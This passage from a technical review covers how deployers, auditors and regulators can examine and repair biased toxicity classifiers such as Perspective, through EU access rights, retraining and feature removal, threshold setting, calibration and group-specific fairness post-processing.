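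*Actionable Auditing* shows improvement on the audited task, but that improvement may not extend to other tasks. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both had been publicly audited. The paper suggests that audits may encourage companies to fix only what the auditors tested. The provider of a toxicity classifier might similarly fix its handling of the word "gay" in English but not of the equivalent words in other languages.

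### When publication makes things worse

There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of a commercial text classifier. The closest case concerns a list of blocked keywords, not a trained model. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) reports that the news outlet sent 86 hate terms to the system advertisers use to find YouTube videos for their ads, and Google blocked only 28. After The Markup shared its findings, Google blocked all but 14, and when reporters asked about those, it blocked 11 more.

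That apparent success is incomplete, because Google changed more than the hate terms. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) tested 62 terms related to social and racial justice and found that Google blocked a third of them. The reporters presented these blocks as a fault, but after seeing the results, Google blocked more than 80% of the terms, including "Black excellence" and "antiracism".

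The reporters also found that Google blocked "Muslim fashion" but not "Christian fashion". Google removed the difference by blocking both. A test that swaps one identity term for the other would then show equal treatment, even though Google now blocked more harmless terms. Auditors who report a gap between two groups should therefore also report both error rates and say which one should fall.

The change also made later audits harder. Before the change, the system returned one kind of empty response for a blocked term and another for gibberish, and The Markup used this difference to recognise blocks. Newly blocked terms returned the same response as gibberish, so outsiders could no longer count them.

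### Reports and feedback channels

An auditor can report a fault to the provider privately, or report it before publishing, as the Gender Shades auditors did. A useful report would include the texts, scores, dates, model version, an error rate from a random sample, and what would count as a repair. In their review of the Perspective literature, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that the organisation behind any future toxicity classifier publish what it changed in response to each finding. Jigsaw kept no public changelog, so an auditor who saw an error disappear after reporting it could not tell whether the report was the reason.

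Providers can also find and publish faults themselves. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" received a high toxicity score just because it named an identity. Jigsaw published this result and later ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues call this rare among commercial providers. Yet in the 2024 audit, "gay" still raised the scores at all five services, including Jigsaw's Perspective. Jigsaw had known about the problem for years and had full access to the model, so access alone evidently does not guarantee a complete fix.

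Perspective's API also had a feedback method, SuggestCommentScore, through which a deployer could submit a comment with the scores it considered correct. Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API* describes these suggestions as training data. A deployer could add the article or the parent comment, score individual passages, and identify its community so that Jigsaw could train a model for that community. The response contained only the comment's languages and a token that the deployer had supplied, so the deployer couldn't tell from it whether anyone would use the correction.

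Deployers' corrections may have had little direct influence on the model. According to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), the labels in the main training set came only from human annotators working offline. A suggested score could not have been one of these labels, though it might have affected which comments Jigsaw sent to the annotators. The comments came from the API's live traffic, so deployers may have influenced the model more through the texts they sent for scoring than through their corrections. Deployers that told the API not to store their comments kept those comments out of this set.

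### Legal powers in the European Union

Two EU laws can require a company to disclose more than its API reveals. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and places the heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Who can ask | What they can get | Does it cover a moderation classifier? |
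|---|---|---|
| Researchers (DSA, Article 40(12)) | Public data from very large platforms | Only its visible effects |
| Vetted researchers (DSA, Article 40(4)) | Non-public data for research on systemic risks | Potentially, if the approved request includes moderation data |
| Auditors hired by the platform (DSA, Article 37) | Relevant data and access to premises | Yes, as part of the yearly audit |
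| European Commission and national regulator (DSA, Articles 40, 69 and 72) | Data and explanations of algorithms; the Commission can also inspect premises and order access to algorithms | Yes |
| Market surveillance authorities (AI Act, Article 74) | Documentation and training data; source code as a last resort | Only if its use is high-risk |
| The EU's AI Office (AI Act, Article 92) | Access to a general-purpose model for evaluation | Only the general-purpose model it may be built on |

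Regulators have the strongest powers. Under the DSA, a very large platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms when regulators ask. The law's recitals say that regulators may also request data on the accuracy of moderation systems and, where appropriate, their training data. This data could show how classifiers A and B differ.

Under EU law, a very large platform whose yearly audit is not fully positive has one month to adopt a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations, and it must justify any it rejects. All but the smallest online services must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and very large platforms must break these down by official EU language.

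Researchers have found their own rights harder to use. For *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers about access to public data under the DSA. Most of those who had applied were still waiting or had been rejected. The interviews ended in February 2025, before the route for vetted researchers opened that October. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access to data, according to Stravato Emes. Even full access to public posts would reveal little about a classifier's false positives, because the posts it removed are no longer public.

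A company that only offers a moderation API probably falls outside the DSA's platform rules, because it scores texts but does not publish them. The platform that calls the API is covered, but it may know no more about the model's weights than an external auditor. The Commission can request information from other companies if it suspects an infringement.

The AI Act covers few text classifiers. Its list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation. A sentiment classifier could count as high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate workers from their messages. The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, so they do not cover ordinary sentiment analysis. The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop systems under a regulator's supervision, but outside auditors have no general right to take part.

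A contract might provide access that the law does not. A large paying customer could ask for error rates by group, advance notice of model changes, or the right to send an auditor. Perspective was free, so most of its users probably had little to bargain with.

### Examining a model without copying it

Providers have reasons to keep their weights secret even from a well-meaning auditor. Competitors could use a leaked moderation model, and anyone who wanted to get insults past the filter could search for weaknesses on their own computer, without a rate limit. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk of a leak.

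One option is a research API, which gives an auditor de facto white-box access by running her analyses on the provider's servers and returning the results. In another version, the provider gives her a mock model and mock data for writing and testing her code, then runs the code on the real model and data.

It is hard to decide which results such an API can safely return. If it returns an activation of 2 and a product of 0.6 for that activation and a weight, the auditor can divide to find that the weight is 0.3. With enough such results, she could reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small part of the weights directly may be less dangerous than allowing this. They also propose a process for settling disputes when a provider considers a request too risky.

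A provider can also invite auditors to work in a secure room on its premises. This gives them more freedom than an API and lets them read guidelines and annotation records that the provider does not want to send out. It is more expensive because the auditors have to travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in a similar way.

Contracts and professional rules add further protection. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, agree with each client on what they may examine, and must follow conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues think that under similar arrangements, an AI auditor might pose no greater risk of a leak than the provider's own employees. They also note that companies have strong incentives to restrict access unless the law requires them to grant it, since a thorough audit might expose poor performance or create legal liability.

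Secure access is also useful after a repair. An auditor could use the provider's fine-tuning examples to check whether the provider simply added her reported comments to the training data. With the old and new weights, she could then run both versions on her held-back comments and on a random sample of the provider's stored traffic to see which errors the repair removed and which it introduced.

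## Repairs that need the weights or the training data

Correcting a classifier's errors at their source requires retraining it or editing its internals, which a deployer with only an API key cannot do. The table shows what a provider could try if its classifier flagged harmless comments about gay people.

| Repair | What the provider does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or rebalancing data | Trains on more harmless comments containing "gay", or makes the existing ones count for more | Training data (outside-the-box) and the ability to retrain |
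| Fine-tuning on failures | Trains further on comments the classifier got wrong, with correct labels | White-box or de facto white-box |
| Training on altered text | Deletes, swaps or misspells words in training comments, keeps the labels and retrains | Training data and the ability to retrain |
| Removing a feature | Finds what responds to gay people inside the network and switches it off | White-box or de facto white-box |

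### How Jigsaw repaired "I am a gay man"

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2017) documents one such repair, to a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, probably because it had seen few harmless uses of "gay" in training. The word appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

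The researchers compared 51 identity terms in this way and added harmless texts for the terms with the worst imbalance. They did this separately for different comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. Suppose 100 short comments contain "gay" and 40 of them are toxic, while 10% of all short comments are toxic. Adding 300 harmless short texts that contain the word lowers the toxic share to 40 in 400, which is also 10%.

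The researchers took the new texts from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 and found that 99.5% were harmless, so the repair needed hardly any labelling. Its 4,620 texts enlarged the training set by 3.6%. As a control, the researchers trained another model with the same number of random article texts.

They tested the models on 77,000 template sentences, such as "I hate all ___" and "I am ___". They measured how far each identity term's error rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The paper gives no unit for these sums, so only the relative changes are easy to interpret.

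| | Original | Random texts added | Harmless identity texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences in false-positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of differences in false-negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The differences in false-positive rate between terms shrank by 29%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. The random texts did not help, so the gain came from the choice of texts rather than their number. Still, most of the variation between terms remained, even on simple sentences built around terms the researchers already knew about.

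### What the repair left behind

Jigsaw then used the technique in Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model by how often each version scored a harmless sentence about one group lower than a toxic sentence about others. From the first version to the sixth, the rate rose from 57% to 84% for "gay" and from 43% to 91% for "homosexual".

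The repair barely changed how harmless sentences ranked against each other. A harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than a harmless sentence about others 98% of the time in the first version and 97% of the time in the sixth. It did lower the scores of harmless sentences with "gay" enough to prevent many false positives at a sensible threshold, but not to the level of other harmless sentences. That fits the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, in which "gay" still raised the scores at all five services.

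Borkan and colleagues also tested the two versions on real comments from online forums. The newer version did better on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data. The improvement was much smaller across comments of all lengths, partly because the older version had shown less bias on longer comments. Results for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. Jigsaw may also have made other changes between the two versions, so the added data may not account for all of the improvement.

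An update can also cause errors on inputs that the old version classified correctly. Suppose the old version classifies 9,000 of 10,000 labelled comments correctly and the new one 9,200. The new version may have fixed 200 errors and introduced none, or fixed 700 and introduced 500. Finding out which requires comparing the two versions comment by comment, using the old model or a saved copy of its scores.

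The Perspective review by Hartmann and colleagues describes a large change of this kind. In 2023, researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, with a newer version of the API. The label changed from toxic to non-toxic for about 10,000 texts and the other way for 232, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Without human labels for those texts, nobody can tell how many of the 10,000 were correctly relabelled and how many were abuse that the new version missed.

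### Retraining on errors or on balanced groups

Fine-tuning on failures, which seems the most direct repair, made classifiers worse on ordinary tweets when Luz de Araujo and Roth tried it with HateCheck sentences. A method called Just Train Twice applies the idea to the whole training set. It trains a classifier, then trains again with the examples the classifier got wrong counting for more.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this method on their sentence-pair task. On a second collection of sentence pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 75.4%, and RoBERTa's from 84.3% to 81.9%. Some of the "errors" were probably mislabeled examples, so the method trained the models harder on wrong labels. They could not use it on Civil Comments because BERT's error rate there, about 3%, was too low.

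Rebalancing helped more on toxicity. The best version retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score. For each suspicious pattern, such as a mention of religion, the researchers drew equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, half of each with the pattern and half without. In this sample, the pattern no longer helps to predict the label.

They then measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities. The table shows the lowest of these 16 accuracies, as a percentage.

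| Repair | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced groups | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Retrain the whole network on balanced groups | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Erase the patterns from the activations | 65.4 | 64.6 |

The best repair lowered BERT's average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%, which seems an acceptable loss. But the repaired classifier still misclassified more than a quarter of the comments in its worst group. On the sentence pairs, the same repair did no better than no repair, so a provider can't assume that a method that works on one task will work on another.

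Another repair they tested trains a small model on the suspicious patterns alone, then teaches the main model to rely less on what the small one can already predict. They compared two lists of patterns, one of insults and the other mostly of identity terms. With the identity terms, the repaired classifier made fewer mistakes on harmless comments and more on toxic ones for all eight identities. A site using it would wrongly flag fewer comments that mention Muslims but miss more attacks on them.

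### Switching off a learned feature

Rebalancing requires someone to know which pattern is the problem. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed SHIFT, a method that doesn't require this knowledge. In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the labels could equally have stood for profession or gender. Without SHIFT, a classifier built on a small language model, Pythia-70M, got only 62% of the professions right on a balanced test with men and women in both jobs.

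SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into features that a person can often recognise.

1. The researchers identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers.
2. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Many of these responded to language associated with women or men.
3. They set those 55 features to zero, which raised accuracy to 88.5%.
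4. They retrained the last layer on the same biased biographies, with the features still switched off. Accuracy reached 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

Switching off 55 random features had no effect. With a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, step 3 alone raised accuracy only from 68% to 76%, and adding the retraining in step 4 raised it to 95%.

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this test is too easy. It reports that a simple classifier got 93.7% right when trained on the biased biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" deleted, so altering the training text worked as well as SHIFT. That classifier used activations from an early layer of the model; with the layer that Marks and colleagues used, the figure was 86.5%. SHIFT still has the advantage that nobody has to suspect gender beforehand, but the biographies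 don't show whether it can find a fault that a word list would miss.

Neither approach is easy to apply to hate speech. Gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, so a classifier loses nothing by ignoring it. A hate-speech classifier that ignored the word "immigrants" could not tell "Immigrants are scum" from "Chess players are scum", and only the first attacks a protected group.

More recent work has not settled how well feature removal works. *SAEBench* (2025) automated the SHIFT test and ran it on the biographies and on Amazon reviews, scoring each autoencoder by how much accuracy removing features restored. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that this score often fell as an autoencoder received more training, which, taken literally, would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using the score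 at all, so a provider can't rely on it to choose an autoencoder for a repair.

Tests of erasure on toxicity and sentence-pair classifiers are also discouraging. On Civil Comments, erasing patterns from the activations helped less than rebalancing did, even though erasure requires more knowledge of the model's internals and Casper and colleagues expect interpretability tools to allow more precise debugging. On the second collection of sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found that erasure cut BERT's accuracy from 80.1% to 62.6%, though RoBERTa's fell by only about two points.

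Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, report a much larger gain from switching off one attention head, a component that combines information from different words. They used gradients to find small wording changes that fooled a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. Switching off one of the classifier's 144 heads raised its accuracy on 2,415 texts altered this way from almost zero to about 70%.

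This figure is probably weak evidence of robustness. The researchers started from 7,400 comments, of which only 583 were toxic, so at least 76% of the 2,415 texts were harmless ones that the attack had made look toxic. A classifier that labelled everything harmless would have scored at least 76%. The head also helped the classifier recognise toxicity. The paper's summary reports a loss of no more than 0.6 percentage points on unaltered text, but switching off this head cut accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3% on a test set that was half toxic. On ToxiGen, training on altered text worked better than switching off heads.

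### Labels that nobody has

Some repairs require knowing which group each training text belongs to. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in 2020, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) tried to stop a classifier from treating African-American English as abusive. They had about 100,000 tweets but no record of the tweeters' dialects, so they used another classifier's guesses, and any mistakes in those guesses carried over into the repair.

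One study trained a second network to recognise a tweet's dialect from the classifier's activations, and trained the classifier to prevent this. The training largely worked, and the second network's accuracy fell from 83% to below 35% in most runs. Yet the difference in false positives between the dialects hardly changed. The training tweets in African-American English included a larger share of abusive ones than the other training tweets did.

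The repair had more effect when the researchers gave both dialects the same mix of normal and abusive tweets. Before the repair, the classifier recognised normal tweets 20 percentage points less often in African-American English than in the other dialect. The repair reduced this gap to 13.5 or 15 points, depending on the version of the method. Part of the reduction helped no one, because it came from additional false positives on other tweets.

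Rules can sometimes replace missing labels. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model write simple rules, such as checking whether a comment contains certain words, and used the results to form their balanced groups. They reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that an earlier study reached with hand-labelled groups. But the rules covered only six of the eight identities, leaving out "male" and "female". Rules also can't easily capture style, so they would be little use for dialect.

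*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses the text of people's profiles to estimate what to erase from a model that predicts helpfulness. This works only if the profiles reveal the protected attribute, and many comment sections have no profiles.

### Replacing the closed classifier

A deployer that switches to a model with downloadable weights can make all these repairs itself. The deployer is then its own provider, so nobody else can change or withdraw its copy. Hartmann and colleagues recommend such models, with clear version numbers, for new research projects.

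Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, and it shares some of Perspective's faults because its makers trained it on Jigsaw's public data. Hartmann and colleagues note that its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities and says that the model scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Because the training data are public, a deployer could repeat Jigsaw's repair by adding harmless examples for the groups it cares about and retraining the model from scratch.

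Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI are language models that classify a text according to a written policy. If a model's maker has not published its training data, the deployer can still fine-tune the model but can't mix the original data with the new examples to limit forgetting.

These models also need more computing power. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion weights and the standard BERT model has 110 million, so Llama Guard 2 needs roughly 70 times as much computation per token. The extra computation hardly matters for a local news site with a few hundred comments a day, but it would be noticeable on a large platform.

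There is little evidence on whether any of these models would be more accurate than Perspective on a real forum. Hartmann and colleagues compared the alternatives by features such as versioning and documentation, but did not test their accuracy or estimate their cost. They note that Perspective performed very poorly on real-world hate speech and still did better than academic models. A deployer that switches to an open model could therefore get a worse classifier. It should label a sample of its own comments and score them with both models while Perspective is still running.

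### Rewriting the policy or changing the weights

When a classifier takes a written policy as input, the deployer can edit the policy, which is quicker than retraining. Suppose the classifier flags the harmless comment "He called my mother a stupid cow and nobody removed it". The deployer can add a sentence to the policy: "Do not flag people who quote abuse in order to complain about it." This takes a minute, needs no labelled data and is easy to undo.

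Changing the policy given to a classifier does not change its weights, because the policy is part of the input. A closed API that accepted a policy would allow the same change, so this is not a benefit of white-box access. If the model has learned to associate "gay" with abuse, an instruction to ignore the word may help with some comments, but the association remains and may affect others. Fine-tuning can weaken the association itself, but it needs labelled examples and suitable hardware, and it can damage the model's performance on other comments.

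Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic, and that people track policy versions no more carefully than model versions. Adding a sentence about quoted abuse to the policy could also let through comments that repeat an insult with approval. The deployer should therefore save the exact policy wording with each result and rerun the classifier on its labelled comments after every policy change, as it would after fine-tuning.

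## Changing the decision made from a fixed score

A site that cannot retrain its classifier or edit the classifier's policy still decides what happens to a comment that scores 0.88. It can move the threshold, convert the score to a probability, use different thresholds for different comments, or ask a second classifier or a person. Moving the threshold only changes how many comments the site flags. The site needs information beyond the score to separate a harmful comment from a harmless one with the same score.

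### What a new threshold can recover

In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's threshold was far too high for ToxiGen. Perspective flagged 24.6% of the hateful texts and 1.2% of the others, an accuracy of about 62%, since half the texts were hateful.

The AUC alone shows that a more accurate threshold exists. Let j be the largest difference between recall and FPR at any threshold. The AUC can then be at most

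1/2 + j − j²/2.

Perspective's AUC was 0.829, so at some threshold its true positive rate must exceed its false positive rate by at least 0.415. At the audited threshold the difference was only 0.234. Some other threshold would therefore have classified at least 71% of the texts correctly.

That threshold would also flag more harmless texts. If its FPR were 20%, for example, its recall would have to be about 62% to reach 71% accuracy. On a forum where 1% of comments are hateful, precision would then drop from 17% to 3%. So the strict threshold may suit a forum with few moderators, even though it is a poor choice for ToxiGen.

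On HateXplain, Google's service caught 96% of the hateful posts but also flagged 77% of the harmless ones, so a site would want a stricter threshold. But the AUC was only 0.522. Given the 96% recall at the audited threshold, an AUC that low means stricter thresholds did no better on average than flagging posts at random.

In the gambling category of Tuzhykov's fraud and abuse test, every harmful English case had a higher risk score than every harmless one (an AUC of 1.000), but the API recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. A deployer could ignore the recommended action and apply its own cutoff to the risk score. The right cutoff would have classified all 236 of these cases correctly, but it would probably make some mistakes on real messages, since language models wrote all the test cases.

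Changing the threshold helps little if the score measures the wrong thing. The Perspective review by Hartmann and colleagues cites a 2025 study that compared toxicity scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, so a value of 0.33 could mean that both were 33%.

### The limit set by the ROC curve

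A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the recall and FPR at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. These are some of its points for the ten invented comments from the news site:

| Threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 67% |

The default threshold of 0.8 is a bad choice here, because 0.85 catches just as many harmful comments with no false flags. A site can also get results between those of two thresholds by flagging some comments at random. If it flags everything above 0.7 and a random half of the comments between 0.2 and 0.7, it can expect a recall of 87.5% and an FPR of 42%. Both figures are better than those for a threshold of 0.4, although commenters would reasonably object to being flagged at random.

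Drawing straight lines between the best points gives the convex hull of the curve. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show that choosing between thresholds at random can reach any point from the hull down to random guessing. A rule that uses only the score cannot go above the hull, provided that harm becomes more common as the score rises. To catch as many harmful comments as possible for a given number of false flags, a site should first flag comments at the scores with the highest ratio of harmful to harmless comments. If harm becomes more common as the score rises, these are the highest scores, so the site should flag from the top down, as a threshold does.

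A site could get all ten comments right by flagging only those that score 0.96, 0.88, 0.74 or 0.22. But this rule is fitted to those ten comments, and the next comment that scores 0.22 will probably be harmless.

A site can get above the hull by using information other than the score. Suppose two comments both score 0.84, one insulting another reader and the other quoting an insult in order to complain about it. Any rule based only on the score treats them alike, but a site that also knows the second author has just reported a comment can let the complaint through. The site can also use the other attribute scores, the thread, the author's history and scores for rewritten versions of the text.

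### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless comment, c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and p the probability that a comment is harmful. Flagging the comment has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and leaving it up has an expected cost of pc_FN. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the resulting rule, which is to flag the comment if the first cost is smaller. That is the case when

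p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If missing an abusive comment is four times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the site should flag any comment with at least a 0.2 probability of being abusive. If a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 0.8.

How much harm an error does depends on what the flag triggers. Jigsaw suggests using Perspective's scores to give commenters feedback, to help moderators review comments and to let readers filter what they see. An unnecessary request to reconsider a comment does little harm, so a site can send one even when the probability that the comment is harmful is low. Deleting a harmless comment is worse, so deletion calls for a higher probability. According to the 2024 audit, platforms also use milder measures such as temporary holds, warning labels and not recommending a post. Each action can have its own threshold.

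### What 0.9 means when harm is rare

The cost rule needs a calibrated probability. A score is calibrated if, among texts that score 0.9, 90% really are harmful. Calibration also depends on how common harm is. A score calibrated on a set that was half harmful is too high for a forum where 1% of comments are harmful. If s is that score and π is the share of harmful comments on the forum, the corrected probability is

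p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

For s = 0.9 and π = 0.01, this gives 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. In terms of odds, a score of 0.9 means 9 to 1 that a comment is harmful when harmful and harmless comments are equally common. With 99 harmless comments for each harmful one, the odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

The last two columns show the balanced-set score at which a site should flag a comment.

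| Share of harmful comments | Meaning of a score of 0.9 | Threshold if both errors are equally bad | Threshold if a miss is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.999 | 0.996 |

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a balanced set, so this correction may suit them, but it relies on two assumptions. The scores must have been well calibrated on the balanced set, and harmful and harmless comments must each have the same distribution of scores on the forum as they did on that set. If the forum's abuse is more implicit, fewer of its harmful comments will reach 0.9. If only a fifth as many did, and nothing else changed, a comment scoring 0.9 would have a less than 2% chance of being harmful, instead of 8%.

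A deployer can check the result by labelling 100 of its own comments that score close to 0.9. If eight are harmful, that is consistent with the correction, although with so few labels the true share could be from 4% to 15%. If 30 are harmful, the deployer should discard the formula and calibrate the score on its own comments.

### Calibrating on a site's own comments

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, describe how to calibrate a black-box score:

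1. Score a large collection of comments.
2. Divide the comments into bands by score, and draw a random sample from each band. An ordinary random sample would contain very few high scores.
3. Have people label the sample.
4. Calculate the share of harmful comments in each band, or fit a smooth curve that turns any score into a probability.
5. Apply the curve to every score in the collection. The average of the resulting probabilities estimates the share of harmful comments.

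Researchers who use a classifier to measure how toxic a debate is need to calibrate its scores. In a simulated collection of 20,000 texts, 20% were harmful. Averaging the raw scores put the share at 39.7%, while averaging the calibrated probabilities put it at 20.4%. Calibration with a strictly increasing function keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot improve the ROC curve. It only helps the site choose where on that curve to operate.

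Reusing the calibration on later comments requires another assumption, about what has changed since it was done. Suppose trolls raid a forum and post more abuse of the usual kind. Harmful and harmless comments each have the same distribution of scores as before, but a larger share of comments are harmful, so a given score now means a higher probability of harm. The prevalence formula works in this case. If a football match instead brings in more comments at every level of rudeness, and a comment scoring 0.7 is as likely to be harmful as it was last week, the site should keep the old calibration curve.

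Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. For the first, they estimated the share of positives by finding the mixture of the two old score distributions that best matched the new scores. For the second, they applied the old calibration curve.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate from score distributions | Estimate from calibration curve |
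|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption was right. Under the wrong assumption, the strong classifier was off by a few points and the weak one by up to 65. A deployer often cannot tell which assumption holds, and both may be partly wrong, but it can calculate the estimate under each assumption and label a new sample if the two differ widely.

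Wu and Resnick also applied the method to Perspective's scores for comments on news topics. They calibrated the scores on comments from August 2021 and estimated the share of toxic comments in each week of 2022. Their estimates averaged 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter and 7.8% for Reddit.

### A threshold for each group

Suppose at a threshold of 0.8, a site flags 30% of harmless comments that mention gay people and 5% of other harmless comments. It could raise the threshold for comments that mention gay people until it flags 5% of the harmless ones too.

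Hardt and colleagues call a rule like this equal opportunity. In their definition, people who deserve the good outcome are equally likely to get it whatever their group. For a comment, the good outcome is publication. Their stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires both the FPR and the recall to be the same for every group. The method works as follows:

1. The deployer labels a sample of comments by harm and by group.
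2. It draws a separate ROC curve for each group.
3. For equal opportunity, it picks the point on each curve that has the chosen FPR, and reads off the threshold.
4. For equalized odds, it needs one combination of FPR and recall that every group can reach. If the curves do not cross at a useful point, it uses two thresholds for some groups and tosses a coin for comments that score between them.

How well a separate threshold works depends on the classifier's fault. If the word "gay" only raises every score, the group's ROC curve matches the others, but each point on it has a higher threshold. Raising the group's threshold then removes the gap. If the classifier is also worse at telling attacks on gay people from harmless comments about them, a higher threshold lowers the group's FPR but misses more attacks. Equalized odds would avoid that difference in recall by making the site's decisions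 on all other comments as poor as those on the worst-served group.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on credit scores, using data on 301,536 people in four racial groups. They calculated how much of the maximum possible profit a lender would keep under each rule:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
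| The same approval rate in every group | 69.8% |

Requiring equalized odds cost the lender more because the score predicted defaults less accurately for some groups. A moderation site would face the same kind of trade-off, though its losses would be different.

The method needs each comment's group both for the labelled sample and when the site makes a decision. A bank may know a customer's race, but a news site rarely knows whether a commenter speaks African-American English. Groups mentioned in a comment are easier to find, though a word list will miss unusual names and mistake some other words for group names. If a comment mentions two groups, as some *HateCheck*-style sentences do, it is unclear which threshold applies. Users might also notice that adding "gay" to an insult gets it past the filter. The original method assumes that the group information is correct, and *Equalized odds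 postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines what happens when it contains errors.

Some APIs return only a label, such as positive, neutral or negative. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, extend the method to this case. For each group, they calculate the probability of replacing each label with another, then choose at random using those probabilities. Always choosing the most likely replacement would lose the fairness guarantee and might reproduce the original labels. When they optimised for overall accuracy on simulated data, 30% of the solutions left at least one label unused. Giving rare groups and labels more weight reduced this to 0.2%.

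### Multiaccuracy Boost

A deployer may not know which groups its classifier treats badly. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, propose a method called Multiaccuracy Boost that searches for them. It needs the classifier's scores and a fairly small set of labelled examples, but no group labels. Applied to comments, it would work like this:

1. The deployer gets a score for each labelled comment and subtracts the correct answer, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A harmless comment that scores 0.64 has an error of +0.64.
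2. It considers three sets, namely all comments, those that originally scored above 0.5 and the rest. False positives and false negatives may have different causes, so it helps to examine them separately.
3. On each set, it trains a simple model, the auditor, to predict the errors from features of the text. These could be embeddings from an open language model.
4. It picks the set where the auditor's predictions match the errors best. If even this match is no stronger than a chosen limit α, it stops.
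5. Otherwise, it lowers the scores in that set where the auditor predicts that they are too high and raises them where it predicts that they are too low. Then it repeats the process, ideally with new labelled comments.

If the classifier overreacts to the word "gay", the auditor can find that it tends to score comments containing the word too high. The deployer then applies the same correction rule to every new comment. Because the rule uses the text as well as the score, it can perform above the ROC hull of the original score.

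Kim and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that identify gender from photographs. The table shows error rates in per cent, including those for a white-box alternative in which they retrained the network's last two layers on the same labelled examples.

| Test set | Group | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
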